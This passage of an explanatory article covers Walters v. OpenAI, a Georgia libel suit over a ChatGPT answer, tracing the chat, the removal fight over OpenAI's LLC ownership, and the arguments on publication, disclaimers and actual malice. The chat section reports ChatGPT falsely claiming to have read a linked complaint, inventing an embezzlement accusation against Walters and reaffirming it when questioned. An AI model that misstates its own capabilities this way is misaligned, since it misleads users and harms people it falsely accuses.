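# Walters v. OpenAI: the January 2024 order that let a ChatGPT libel claim proceed

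## The ChatGPT exchange, the lawsuit and the law of libel

In June 2023 Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, for libel over an answer that falsely described him as the defendant in an embezzlement suit. On 11 January 2024 Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court, a Georgia trial court, denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss. Cason's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2024) is one paragraph long and contains no reasons. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, covered the order under the headline *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*. OpenAI won before the same judge in May 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025).

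The people involved are all connected to the American gun-rights movement. Walters hosts Armed American Radio, a nationally syndicated show about gun rights. The ChatGPT user was Fred Riehl, a journalist who edits the gun-rights news site AmmoLand and had been Walters' friend for more than a decade. Riehl also sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), an advocacy group in Washington State led by its founder, Alan Gottlieb. Most of these details come from a brief by one of the parties, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), though it cites Walters' own testimony for the friendship.

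Accounts of Walters' tie to the foundation differ. In his complaint, he denied any employment or official relationship with it, while OpenAI called him a semi-official spokesperson. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) lists him as its East Coast media spokesperson. Neither side suggests that he ever handled the foundation's money.

### The chat of 3 May 2023

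On 3 May 2023 SAF, Gottlieb and others sued Robert Ferguson, the attorney general of Washington, over his office's investigation of the foundation. Riehl received a press release that day with a link to the complaint. He first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT and asked for a summary, which was accurate by OpenAI's account. He then closed that conversation, opened another and supplied only the link.

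The first reply in the new conversation correctly stated that ChatGPT had no internet access and could not retrieve documents, and that a lawyer would be a better source. Riehl entered the link again with no other text. This time the output contained an apology, a claim that ChatGPT had reviewed the document, and a summary of an embezzlement case against an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of SAF. Riehl entered the link a third time and asked whether ChatGPT could read it. The reply was yes, and it identified the treasurer as Mark Walters.

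In ChatGPT's account, Gottlieb was suing Walters for defrauding the foundation. Walters had supposedly spent its funds on himself, falsified its financial records and bank statements, and withheld reports from its leaders. None of this was true. The real lawsuit was not about bookkeeping, Walters was not a party to it, and he had never been the foundation's treasurer or chief financial officer.

Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT produced one in the style of a court filing. He asked for the whole complaint, and ChatGPT produced that too. The text, which Walters attached to his *Complaint* (2023), is fictional but detailed. It has a caption from the federal court in Seattle and counts for breach of fiduciary duty and fraud, and it alleges vacations and clothing bought with SAF's money and losses above $5 million. A few details were right, such as Walters living in Georgia,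 but the case number was wrong. When the output broke off partway through the closing list of demands, Riehl pasted the fragment back in and asked ChatGPT to finish it, which it did.

Riehl then asked more probing questions. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2023) reproduces much of this part of the log, with times. At 16:18 he asked for news reports of the case, and the reply was that ChatGPT had no real-time news. A minute later he asked about its "current database" and got a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, meaning that the model's training text largely ended about twenty months before the Ferguson suit. At about 16:30 he asked for a list of the other files in the same web folder. The reply was that ChatGPT could not see the folder but could "access and analyze the text content of files that are publicly accessible" online.

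That last statement was false, because Riehl was using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no internet connection. OpenAI quotes the passage as another warning that Riehl ignored, but it also counts against OpenAI, because by then the chat contained one accurate denial of web access and at least two false claims to have it.

Shortly after 18:00, more than two hours after the first reply, Riehl asked whether any of this was real "or is it all a fabrication", and why the answer had nothing to do with the document. The output again described a complaint by Gottlieb against Walters as genuine. Riehl replied that this was completely false.

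Riehl had also phoned Gottlieb, who told him that the accusation was invented. The parties disagree about when he called. According to Walters' *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Third Motion to Dismiss* (2023), Riehl challenged ChatGPT first and checked with Gottlieb afterwards. OpenAI, relying later on Riehl's sworn testimony, placed the call before his final challenges to ChatGPT. According to Eric Goldman's blog, Riehl recognised the hallucination (a false output that a language model presents as fact) within 90 minutes. If the 90 minutes began with the first reply, OpenAI's sequence is more likely. Riehl never published the accusation.

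Walters dated the chat to 4 May in both versions of his complaint, while OpenAI, citing the logs, dated it to 3 May. The confusion probably arose because Riehl and Walters each re-entered the original prompt on 4 May, within minutes of each other, to see whether the accusation would come back. ChatGPT instead described a different lawsuit between different parties. Walters' lawyer used 3 May in a later brief, so the earlier date appears correct.

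Throughout the chat, a line under the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Users had to click through a similar notice when they logged in. In its terms of use, on which it later based much of its defence, OpenAI also told users to check the accuracy of what they received.

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, generates text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next, given its training and the conversation so far. The first of the two conversations on 3 May included text from the real complaint, so the likely words were mostly accurate. In the second, the model had only the characters of a web address. These included the foundation's domain name, a year and month, and the word "Complaint", which could steer the model towards a lawsuit involving SAF but gave no information about what the lawsuit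 alleged. The model filled the gap with what complaints usually contain. Each invention then became part of the conversation and made the next one more likely. For example, after a summary that named Walters, a request for "the paragraph" about him made an invented paragraph a likely response. One guess about why his name came up is that it appeared near the foundation's in the training text. The process also involves chance, which would explain why the same prompt led to a different invented case the next day.

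### The original and amended complaints

Walters filed his complaint in Gwinnett County on 5 June 2023, about a month after the chat. OpenAI was the only defendant. He asked for general and punitive damages (punitive damages are meant to punish rather than compensate) in amounts to be set at trial, plus costs and attorney's fees. He also requested a jury. Riehl signed a statement under penalty of perjury that the complaint truthfully described his interaction with ChatGPT.

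In this first version of his complaint, Walters gave little support for his allegations about OpenAI's state of mind. He alleged that the company was negligent, that it "knew or should have known" the statements were false or recklessly disregarded their falsity, and that it was aware ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts.

Walters' *Amended Complaint* (2023), filed on 8 September after OpenAI had moved the case to federal court, was largely an attempt to fill that gap. He added press and journal reports about hallucinations, and pointed out that SAF publishes the names of its officers, so anyone could have checked who its treasurer was. He also added two remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In *Fortune* in June 2023, Altman had predicted that hallucinations would be in "a much, much better place" within a year and a half or two years. In the other, he said he probably trusted ChatGPT's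 answers "the least of anybody on Earth."

This material is uneven evidence of what OpenAI knew on 3 May. Only one of the three reports, from *IEEE Spectrum* in March 2023, came out before the chat, and the *Fortune* interview came out after it. But there was never much doubt that OpenAI knew in general that ChatGPT could be inaccurate, because the company printed a warning about this under every text box.

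A smaller change in the wording may matter more. The amended complaint alleged that Riehl had questioned *OpenAI* about the accuracy of the statements and that *OpenAI* had insisted they were accurate, though Riehl's exchange was with ChatGPT. If the chatbot's output counts as the company's own speech, OpenAI repeated an accusation after someone had challenged it, which sounds reckless. Otherwise the allegation is weaker, because nobody at OpenAI had heard of Walters that afternoon.

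### What a libel plaintiff has to prove

Libel is defamation in writing: a false statement of fact that injures a person's reputation. Walters' *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) lists four elements from Georgia case law:

1. a false and defamatory statement about the plaintiff;
2. an unprivileged communication of it to a third party;
3. fault on the defendant's part, amounting at least to negligence;
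4. special harm, or a statement of a kind that supports a claim without special harm.

The first element covers only statements that a reasonable reader could take, in context, as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Satire usually falls outside it. Calling a text "fiction" does not by itself take it outside the law of libel, because a reasonable reader could still take a passage in it as factual.

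The second element is publication, which in libel law means communication of the statement to anyone other than the person it is about. No printing is necessary, and one reader is enough. ("Unprivileged" excludes settings where the law protects even false statements, such as testimony in court.)

"Special harm" in the fourth element means a concrete loss that the plaintiff can prove, such as a cancelled contract. Walters claimed no such loss and relied instead on libel per se, a category of statements so plainly damaging that Georgia law requires no proof of special harm. It includes accusations of a crime, such as embezzlement, and charges against someone in their trade or profession.

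Fault is the difficult element in this case because the standard depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person need only show negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure, meaning someone who is famous enough or involved enough in a particular public controversy, must prove actual malice. This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it does not require ill will. The US Supreme Court set this standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), and the plaintiff must meet it with clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than usual in civil cases.

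Some plaintiffs must meet the higher standard only on certain subjects. Richard Jewell, the security guard who discovered the bomb in Atlanta's Olympic Park, gave interviews that millions of people saw, but a Georgia court treated him as a public figure only for the controversy over the park's safety.

Recklessness is also narrower here than in ordinary speech, because it requires the defendant to have been aware that the statement was probably false. An editor who prints a story without checking it may be negligent, but one who prints it despite serious doubts has acted with actual malice. This test works well enough for a newspaper, because a person wrote or approved the sentence and a court can ask what that person believed. OpenAI maintained that none of its employees knew of the sentence about Walters before Riehl read it. Much therefore depends on whether knowing that a system often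 invents things amounts to knowing that a particular output is probably false, and the parties disagreed about this.

### Motions to dismiss and summary judgment

Cason's January 2024 order settled none of these points, because a motion to dismiss does not require proof. In such a motion, the defendant argues that the case should end at the outset because the complaint could not support a legal claim even if its allegations were true. The judge assumes they are true and resolves doubts in the plaintiff's favour.

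A motion to dismiss is unusually hard to win in Georgia. The state follows notice pleading, under which a complaint need only tell the defendant the general nature of the claim. The details come out in discovery, when the parties exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. A judge should dismiss only if the allegations show with certainty that the plaintiff could not win under any provable set of facts, and the defendant establishes that the plaintiff could not possibly introduce evidence, within the framework of the complaint, that would justify relief. Both sides quoted this test to Cason in nearly identical words. Walters added, citing the Georgia Court of Appeals' decision in *Webb v. Bank of America* (2014), that a complaint need not set out every element of the claim and that a defendant's own version of the facts is not a ground for dismissal.

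The test is lenient when applied to the fault element. Walters alleged that OpenAI was reckless, and at this stage it was enough that some evidence consistent with his complaint might show it. He did not have to show that recklessness was even probable.

Summary judgment comes later and requires much more of the plaintiff. After the parties have gathered evidence, the judge can decide the case without a trial if no material fact is in genuine dispute and one side must win as a matter of law. The judge still views the facts in the light most favourable to the party opposing the motion, but those facts must now be supported by evidence. A defendant doesn't have to disprove the claim and can instead point out that the record contains no evidence for one of its elements. The plaintiff must then produce specific evidence on that element and can no longer rely on the complaint's allegations.

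## Removal to federal court and return to Georgia

The case spent more than three months in federal court before Cason considered it. OpenAI removed it from Gwinnett County to the federal district court in Atlanta on 14 July 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's case summary, *Open AI Moves to Dismiss Defamation Claim in Georgia Federal Court* (2023). A defendant can remove a case (transfer it from state to federal court) without the plaintiff's consent, but must show that the federal court has the power to hear it. Otherwise the federal judge remands the case (sends it back to state court).

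On 21 July, a week after the removal, OpenAI filed its first motion to dismiss. OpenAI (2023) argued that Walters' complaint failed under libel law and that courts in Georgia lacked personal jurisdiction, meaning power over OpenAI as a defendant, because the company was from Delaware and California. The jurisdiction argument was consistent with the removal, since a defendant can say that federal courts may hear a certain type of case and still deny that a court in Georgia may hear it against that defendant. Judge Michael Brown never ruled on these arguments because a problem with the removal came first.

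### Why OpenAI's owners mattered

Libel is a matter of state law, and most state-law claims stay in state court. OpenAI relied on an exception called diversity jurisdiction, which lets federal courts hear state-law claims over $75,000 when no plaintiff shares a state of citizenship with any defendant. The fake embezzlement complaint that ChatGPT wrote, which Walters attached to his real one, provides a simple example. It describes Gottlieb as a citizen of Washington and Walters as a citizen of Georgia, and puts more than $75,000 at stake. With only one person on each side, diversity jurisdiction would be hard to dispute in that case.

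A company's citizenship depends on its legal form. A corporation is a citizen of at most two states, the one where it incorporated and the one where it has its principal place of business. Congress wrote that rule into the diversity statute but wrote no general rule for limited liability companies (LLCs). Courts treat an LLC like a partnership and count the citizenships of all its owners, who are called members. If a member is itself an LLC, the court has to look at that company's members too, and so on until it reaches only people and corporations.

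The defendant, OpenAI, L.L.C., was a limited liability company. If it had been a corporation with the same headquarters and state of formation, it would have been a citizen of only Delaware and California. Walters is a citizen of Georgia, so citizenship would not have prevented removal.

Brown questioned the court's jurisdiction himself, though neither party had raised the issue. Federal judges must do so when they doubt their jurisdiction, even if both sides are content to stay in federal court. According to Law360's *Judge's Order Questions Jurisdiction Over ChatGPT Defamation Case* (9 August 2023), the defect he saw was that OpenAI's notice of removal stated only vaguely that none of its entities resided in Georgia. He ordered the company to show why he should not remand the case.

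OpenAI argued later in August that the case should stay, and it filed a description of its ownership. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Who Can Sue OpenAI in Federal Court, Under State Law Claims* reproduces the description, which has seven layers of LLCs:

| LLC | Members | Citizenship OpenAI gave for members that were not LLCs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, L.L.C. (the defendant) | OpenAI OpCo, LLC | |
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | OpenAI Global, LLC | |
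| OpenAI Global, LLC | Microsoft Corporation; OAI Corporation, LLC | Microsoft: Washington |
| OAI Corporation, LLC | OpenAI Holdings, LLC | |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | OpenAI, Inc.; Aestas, LLC; others, unnamed | OpenAI, Inc.: Delaware and California. Unnamed members: California and Michigan, or other countries |
| Aestas, LLC | Aestas Management Company, LLC | |
| Aestas Management Company, LLC | Unnamed | 20 states and the District of Columbia, or other countries |

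By this account, OpenAI was a citizen of 20 states and the District of Columbia, as well as of other countries. The Volokh Conspiracy pointed out that a Californian or a North Dakotan suing OpenAI for libel would therefore generally have to stay in state court, while a Georgian or an Ohioan could end up in federal court. It suggested that this might show the rule was foolish, but accepted that it was the law.

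OpenAI named the corporations in the table and gave their states, so the problem lay with the unnamed members of OpenAI Holdings and Aestas Management Company. If one member of Aestas Management Company had been an investor living permanently in Savannah, that investor's Georgia citizenship would have passed to Aestas Management Company, then to Aestas, LLC, and on through every LLC in the table to the defendant. Walters and OpenAI would then have been citizens of the same state, and the federal court would have had no jurisdiction over the case. This would have been true however small the investor's stake, and even if the investor had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

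OpenAI said that Aestas Management Company had no members from Georgia. But it listed the members' states without naming the members, so neither Brown nor Walters could check the claim.

### The "one last chance" order and the remand

While this question was open, Walters filed an amended complaint on 8 September, adding allegations about hallucinations and recklessness. An amended complaint replaces the original, so OpenAI's July motion targeted a complaint that was no longer in effect. OpenAI then moved to dismiss the amended complaint too, as the broadcasting trade publication RBR reported in *OpenAI Seeks To Dismiss Radio Host's Amended Court Complaint*.

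In a 22 September order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Demands List of All Indirect Co-Owners of OpenAI*, Brown called OpenAI's account of the two companies' citizenship insufficient. He required OpenAI to "affirmatively identify by name each member of an LLC" and give the specific facts that made each member a citizen of a particular state. He gave the company "one last chance" to do this, in a single consolidated document, by 6 October. If it failed, he would remand the case.

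On 6 October OpenAI withdrew its notice of removal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Model" Lawsuit Against OpenAI Headed Back to Georgia Court* quotes the company's stated reason, that it "is not in a position to provide further information beyond its prior filings." The Volokh Conspiracy had predicted that OpenAI would file the list, that the case would stay in federal court, and that businesspeople and journalists would enjoy seeing the whole ownership structure in one document.

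Reporters read this sentence differently. *OpenAI Withdraws Removal Of ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2023), from the litigation news publisher Mealey's, reported that the company told Brown it *could not* identify each member and its citizenship. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Defamation Suit Gets Sent Back to Georgia State Court* (2023) reported that OpenAI said it *would not* reveal more of its structure. The company's words fit either reading, and they don't amount to an admission that any of its members was a Georgian. Although OpenAI failed to prove that the parties were diverse, nobody showed that they weren't.

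Walters opposed OpenAI's motion to dismiss, arguing that the court should return the suit to state court instead, according to a 17 October entry in *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, Law360's running list of its coverage. Brown returned it on 25 October.

He also denied the second motion to dismiss. Law360 (2023) reported that he denied it *as moot*, meaning that there was nothing left for him to decide. The federal court lacked jurisdiction, so he could not rule on whether Walters had a good libel claim. In a brief to the state court five weeks later, Walters wrote that the federal court had "denied the second motion to dismiss and remanded the case". This is true but omits the reason for the denial, and a reader could easily think that a federal judge had found the claim strong enough to proceed.

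### The dispute over attorney's fees

Walters had asked for about $8,400 in attorney's fees incurred because of the removal. Federal law allows a judge who remands a case to make the defendant pay the plaintiff's costs and attorney's fees. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Martin v. Franklin Capital* (2005), whether the judge should do so usually depends on whether the defendant had an objectively reasonable basis for the removal.

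OpenAI opposed the request, and Brown denied it in a single sentence of the remand order: "The Court DENIES Plaintiff's Motion for Costs and Attorney's Fees."

Walters appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Georgia, Florida and Alabama. Law360's *Mark Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* summarises the briefs. In December 2023 Walters argued that OpenAI had removed the case knowing it did not want to disclose the information that would have established jurisdiction. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that it had an objectively reasonable basis for removal. Walters also argued, more narrowly, that Brown at least owed him an explanation.

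Walters won on the narrower argument. On 1 April 2024, a three-judge panel of the Eleventh Circuit vacated the denial of fees in a three-page opinion, *Mark Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2024), and sent the question back to Brown for an explanation. The court reviews such decisions only for abuse of discretion, a lenient standard, but the panel wrote that it could not tell whether the decision was correct without any explanation. It did not say that OpenAI owed the fees. Cason had already denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss in state court, and the Eleventh Circuit's ruling did not affect that case.

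In July 2024, Brown explained why he had not awarded fees. According to Mealey's (2024), he said diversity had appeared clear enough that Walters himself did not challenge it until the court alerted him to a possible defect. This is decent evidence that the removal looked reasonable when OpenAI filed it. It is a weaker answer to Walters' complaint that OpenAI never intended to supply the proof, since a plaintiff who knew nothing of the company's private ownership could hardly have objected on that ground in July 2023. Walters does not appear to have appealed again, so the denial stood.

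### What the remand changed

The remand did not change the libel law that applied to Walters' claim. Federal judges in diversity cases apply state law to the claim itself, so Walters would have had to prove the same elements before Brown as before Cason. But federal judges follow federal procedure, and the federal test for a motion to dismiss is stricter for plaintiffs than Georgia's.

The federal test comes from two Supreme Court decisions, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). A complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, not merely conceivable. The judge first sets aside statements that only repeat the legal elements, such as "the defendant was reckless". The judge then assumes that the remaining factual allegations are true and asks whether they support a reasonable inference that the defendant is liable. Georgia's notice pleading has no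 comparable step.

OpenAI had based part of its July 2023 motion on this difference. It relied on *Michel v. NYP Holdings* (2016), in which the Eleventh Circuit held that a public figure must plead facts that support a reasonable inference of actual malice. The court had disregarded a bare allegation that the defendants were "reckless" in publishing an article. OpenAI said that Walters' original complaint had the same flaw, because its only direct allegation of actual malice was one sentence that followed the wording of the legal test. Walters had also alleged that OpenAI knew ChatGPT sometimes made up facts. The company answered that actual malice concerns the particular statement the plaintiff is suing over.

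The amended complaint would have been harder to dismiss on this ground, but it might still have failed. Under the federal test, Brown would probably have ignored its sentence that OpenAI "was reckless in its disregard of the falsity of its statements." He would have considered the material Walters had added, but most of it concerned ChatGPT's general unreliability. If he had accepted OpenAI's view that knowing of such general unreliability is insufficient, he could have dismissed the case before any discovery.

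Brown could also have let the claim continue. The requirement in *Michel* applies to public figures, so he would have had to agree with OpenAI that Walters was one. Otherwise Walters would have needed to plead only negligence, and a company that releases a system it knows is unreliable is easier to describe as negligent than as reckless. Even if Brown had treated Walters as a public figure, he might have found recklessness plausible because ChatGPT repeated the accusation after Riehl questioned it. A federal court might therefore have reached a different result, but no federal judge ever applied the plausibility test to either version of the complaint.

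The case returned to Gwinnett County with the amended complaint, which Walters had written while facing the federal standard but now had to defend only under Georgia's. On 1 November, a week after the remand, OpenAI filed its third motion to dismiss. For this motion, OpenAI had to argue that the allegations showed "with certainty" that Walters could not win.

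## The arguments for and against dismissal

In its third motion to dismiss, OpenAI argued that Riehl had not read the ChatGPT output as defamatory and could not reasonably have done so, and that the company had neither published the output nor acted with actual malice. It also argued that Georgia courts had no jurisdiction over it. It asked Cason to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would have stopped Walters from filing it again.

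Walters replied on 30 November 2023. He argued generally that OpenAI was quibbling over factual details that belong in discovery, when notice pleading required him only to say what he was claiming. He then answered the arguments one at a time, mostly in a paragraph or two, and did not address several of the decisions OpenAI had cited.

### The full chat log

Much of the motion depended on documents that were not in Walters' complaint but that OpenAI had attached to its answer, the formal response to a complaint. They included logs of Riehl's chats on 3 and 4 May, a log of Walters' own chat on 4 May, the terms of use, and material about Walters' career. To argue that the judge could consider them at this early stage, OpenAI cited *Love v. Fulton County Board of Tax Assessors* (2021), a Georgia Supreme Court decision that lets courts consider exhibits attached to the complaint and the answer.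 It also cited *Hoffman-Pugh v. Ramsey* (2002), in which a federal appeals court applying Georgia law considered a whole book when the plaintiff had sued over one statement in it.

Walters discussed neither decision. He relied on *Webb*, under which a defendant's own version of the facts is a matter for discovery.

These rules are compatible. Under *Love* a judge may read an exhibit, but under *Webb* should not accept the defendant's account of what it proves. OpenAI therefore had a good case for putting the log before Cason, especially since Walters had quoted parts of the same chat, but a weaker one for asking Cason to decide from the log what Riehl believed.

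Some of the log was also unfavourable to OpenAI. The company accused Walters of hiding the log's warnings, but its own excerpts omit the replies in which ChatGPT first accused Walters. They do include one later assurance that the complaint was genuine, because Riehl pasted it into a message calling that assurance false.

### Whether anyone took the accusation as fact

OpenAI's first argument about the libel claim itself was that ChatGPT's accusation could not have injured Walters' reputation because nobody believed it. In *Sigmon v. Womack* (1981), the Georgia Court of Appeals held that a claim fails without evidence that anyone read the text and "understood it in a libelous sense". Riehl was the only reader the complaint mentioned, and he had told ChatGPT that its account was completely false.

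Walters replied that Riehl had questioned the accusation, which is different from disbelieving it. Riehl challenged ChatGPT and checked with Gottlieb. In Walters' view, OpenAI could win at this stage only by proving with certainty that Riehl did not believe what he read, and nobody could know that before discovery.

Walters had the better of this argument at the pleading stage. *Sigmon* concerns an absence of evidence, which is hard to establish before anyone has gathered evidence. The quoted test is also about understanding rather than belief, and a reader can understand a sentence as an accusation of embezzlement while doubting it. OpenAI cited decisions from New Jersey for the broader rule that disbelief defeats a claim. OpenAI's account of Riehl was also strained. The company wrote that he "knew the information was false but spread it anyway", but it named only Gottlieb and Walters as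 people who heard the accusation from him, and they were the obvious people to ask if he was unsure.

OpenAI's second argument was that no reasonable reader could have taken the output as fact, whatever Riehl thought. Its main authority was *Bollea v. World Championship Wrestling* (2005), in which the wrestler Hulk Hogan, whose real name was Terry Bollea, sued over a speech at a wrestling event. The Georgia Court of Appeals treated the speech as part of the show's fictional storyline. OpenAI argued that its warnings had a similar effect. Besides the notices on the screen, the terms of use said that "the probabilistic nature of machine learning" might lead to incorrect output about real people. They also told users not to rely on OpenAI's models as their only source of legal advice.

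Walters called "probabilistic" a euphemism for "maybe not true". He wrote that, under OpenAI's theory, the company was like a gossip who begins wild accusations with "Now this may not be true, but…."

Eugene Volokh's *Large Libel Models* (2023), an independent analysis of how existing American defamation law would apply to AI output, supports Walters on the general warnings. Volokh, a law professor, also published the article in draft on The Volokh Conspiracy, the blog he founded. One instalment, *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties*, considers a gossip paper that labels a false story as rumour. The gossip paper is still liable, because people who repeat an accusation are responsible for it even if they say they don't believe it. A newspaper likewise could not protect itself with a front-page notice that it sometimes prints inaccurate information.

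Volokh accepted that a disclaimer can work if it tells readers that a text is fiction. The wrestling storyline in *Bollea* was not offered as a report of real events, whereas AI companies promote products such as ChatGPT as generally reliable while acknowledging some risk of error. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024), a short summary of the case, describes OpenAI as suggesting that probabilistic outputs can never be factual assertions. If a court accepted that, no ChatGPT output could be libellous, however confident its wording and however many people believed it.

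OpenAI had a narrower argument that Volokh's examples do not answer. Besides the general notice, Riehl had seen ChatGPT say in the same chat that it could not open the document. A gossip columnist who describes a court file after admitting to not having read it gives readers a much stronger reason for doubt than the word "rumour" does. But ChatGPT then claimed to have read the file after all. A judge could still have decided the question at the outset. In *Empire South Realty Advisors v. Younan* (2023), which OpenAI cited, the Georgia Court of Appeals upheld a dismissal because the statement was not a defamatory statement of fact. But a judge who thought reasonable readers might differ about ChatGPT's mixed messages had good reason to wait. The narrower argument is also close to the one on which OpenAI won in 2025, judging by a summary from the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026).

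### Publication and the terms of use

OpenAI next argued that it had published nothing, because ChatGPT was a tool that helped Riehl write his own drafts. It relied heavily on its terms of use, which called a user's prompts "Inputs" and ChatGPT's replies "Outputs", treated both as the user's content, and assigned OpenAI's rights in the outputs to the user. The terms also made the user responsible for ensuring that the content broke no law. A separate sharing and publication policy required a human to "take ultimate responsibility for the content being published". It included a suggested notice for users to print, stating that the author had reviewed, edited and revised the generated text.

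OpenAI argued that Riehl was both the author and the owner of the accusation, so the company had not communicated it to a third party. It compared ChatGPT to a word processor's spellcheck.

Walters answered that ChatGPT's output had reached Riehl, and that under the Georgia code a libel is published once it reaches anyone "other than the party libeled". He also cited *Sigmon* for this rule, a case OpenAI had itself cited on defamatory meaning.

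OpenAI cannot easily avoid the statute. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases* points out that a personal letter or a telephone call counts as publication, so it doesn't matter that ChatGPT answered one user in private. OpenAI's policy used the word in its everyday sense, to mean users releasing a text to the public. The policy might have helped the company if Riehl had run the story on AmmoLand and Walters had sued over the article, but Riehl ran nothing, and Walters sued over what ChatGPT told Riehl.

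A user's ownership of ChatGPT's output does not settle whether OpenAI published it to the user. A private investigator who writes a report for a client has told the client what is in it, even if the client owns the report. ChatGPT also differs from a spellchecker, which corrects words the user has typed. Riehl had typed nothing about embezzlement or Mark Walters before ChatGPT produced the accusation.

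#### Murray v. ILG Technologies

OpenAI's best authority on publication was the Eleventh Circuit's *Lloyd Dan Murray, Jr. v. ILG Technologies, LLC* (2020), which also concerned false output from software. ILG supplied the program that Georgia's Office of Bar Admissions used to run the bar exam. Graders marked an applicant's essays again if the total was within five points of the passing score, 270 out of 400, and the program was supposed to keep the higher essay mark. In July 2015 and February 2016 the calculation did not properly include the new marks, and the office told several people who had passed that they had failed. Some of them sued ILG for defamation, among other claims. ILG blamed the office for the error, but the court assumed that the software was at fault.

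The applicants lost on the issue of publication. The office, not ILG, had posted the list of successful candidates online. The Eleventh Circuit wrote that the applicants had cited no law showing that the transfer of results from the software to the office was a publication. Even if it was, the court held, it fell within a Georgia exception for communications inside a company or association to someone whose duty or authority gives them reason to receive the information.

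That case resembles Walters' because in both, a company supplied software under a contract, the software produced something false about other people, and the company delivered the output only to its customer. OpenAI argued that the exception covered Riehl too, because only the terms of use gave him authority to receive the output.

But the exception fits Riehl badly. The bar office's staff received exam results to carry out their official duties, whereas Riehl was a member of the public with no role at OpenAI. If accepting a company's terms were enough to make a customer part of the company, a newspaper could argue that it does not publish to its subscribers. ILG's program also calculated results from marks that graders had supplied, while ChatGPT generated the accusation itself.

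OpenAI also overstated *Murray* when it said the court had held that software tools do not "publish" to their users. The court said only that the applicants had cited no law to the contrary, then gave the exception as an alternative ground. Federal appeals courts do not treat unpublished opinions like *Murray* as binding precedent, and a Georgia judge need not follow a federal court's reading of Georgia law anyway. *Murray* was also decided at summary judgment, after discovery. Walters could have made all these points, but his brief does not mention the case.

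A better defence of the drafting-tool idea may be that AI output is a useful starting point for research. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* calls this perhaps the strongest argument for giving AI companies immunity from libel claims. That usefulness is a reason to protect the companies, but it does not show that ChatGPT communicated nothing to Riehl.

#### The absence of Section 230

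OpenAI's memorandum does not mention Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Under the law, an online service is not the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". That term covers anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

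Lawyers disagree about whether Section 230 protects generated text. Those who think it does argue that a language model recombines what other people wrote in response to a user's request, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites. Those who disagree argue that the model composes new sentences, so its developer is at least partly responsible for creating them. Hallucinations are the hardest outputs to protect because the false claim may not exist anywhere else. If nobody else had accused Walters of embezzlement, it is difficult to say who else provided the information.

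OpenAI's claim that Riehl was the author could also have supported a Section 230 defense, because if he created the text, he was the other provider that the statute requires. The company made the authorship argument only under libel law and did not explain why. Perhaps it did not want the first ruling on Section 230 and chatbots to come from a case in which the user had supplied so little.

The law was still unsettled in late 2025, when the James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, proposed changing it. Under its proposal, an AI company would count as the provider of a defamatory hallucination only under several conditions, including concrete harm and the company's failure to act within a reasonable time after someone notified it. Walters alleged neither a specific loss nor a warning to anyone on OpenAI's staff.

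### Public figure status and actual malice

OpenAI argued that Walters was famous enough to be a public figure in general. He described himself as a host heard on hundreds of stations six days a week and as the "Loudest Voice In America Fighting For Gun Rights", and he had published three books. OpenAI compared him to the plaintiff in *Celle v. Filipino Reporter Enterprises* (2000), a radio commentator well known among Filipino Americans in the New York area, whom a federal appeals court treated as a public figure. OpenAI also argued that even if Walters was not famous in general, he was a public figure on the subject of the Second Amendment Foundation and gun-rights advocacy.

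Walters answered that public figure status is a mixed question of fact and law that courts must decide case by case. He also wrote that OpenAI had not said which kind of public figure he was supposed to be, but it had named both. A stronger argument would have been that the more limited status depends on a particular public controversy, and OpenAI had named only a broad subject, gun rights. That subject does not obviously include the question of who kept the foundation's books.

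OpenAI's argument that Walters was a public figure was one of its stronger ones. Its evidence came largely from Walters' own publicity, so he could not easily claim that he needed discovery to learn how well known he was.

If Walters was a public figure, he had to prove actual malice. OpenAI argued, as it had in federal court, that actual malice depends on what the defendant thought about the specific statement in dispute. It cited *Turner v. Wells* (2018), in which the Eleventh Circuit asked whether the defendant "actually entertained serious doubts" about the published account. OpenAI also argued that a language model cannot know, or recklessly disregard, whether a particular output is true, and concluded that Walters could not prove actual malice under any set of facts.

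Walters responded mostly by repeating allegations from his complaint, including that OpenAI had not tried to verify its statements after Riehl questioned them. He added that the company "clearly knew its system generated blatantly false statements", and quoted Altman's remark that he trusted ChatGPT less than anybody else did. He cited no decision in which this kind of general knowledge was enough.

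Volokh takes a position between these two. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he argued that AI output deserves as much First Amendment protection as a newspaper, partly because readers benefit from it. The actual malice rule would therefore protect AI companies too. He thought it highly unlikely that a company would know, when designing a model, that it would defame a particular person.

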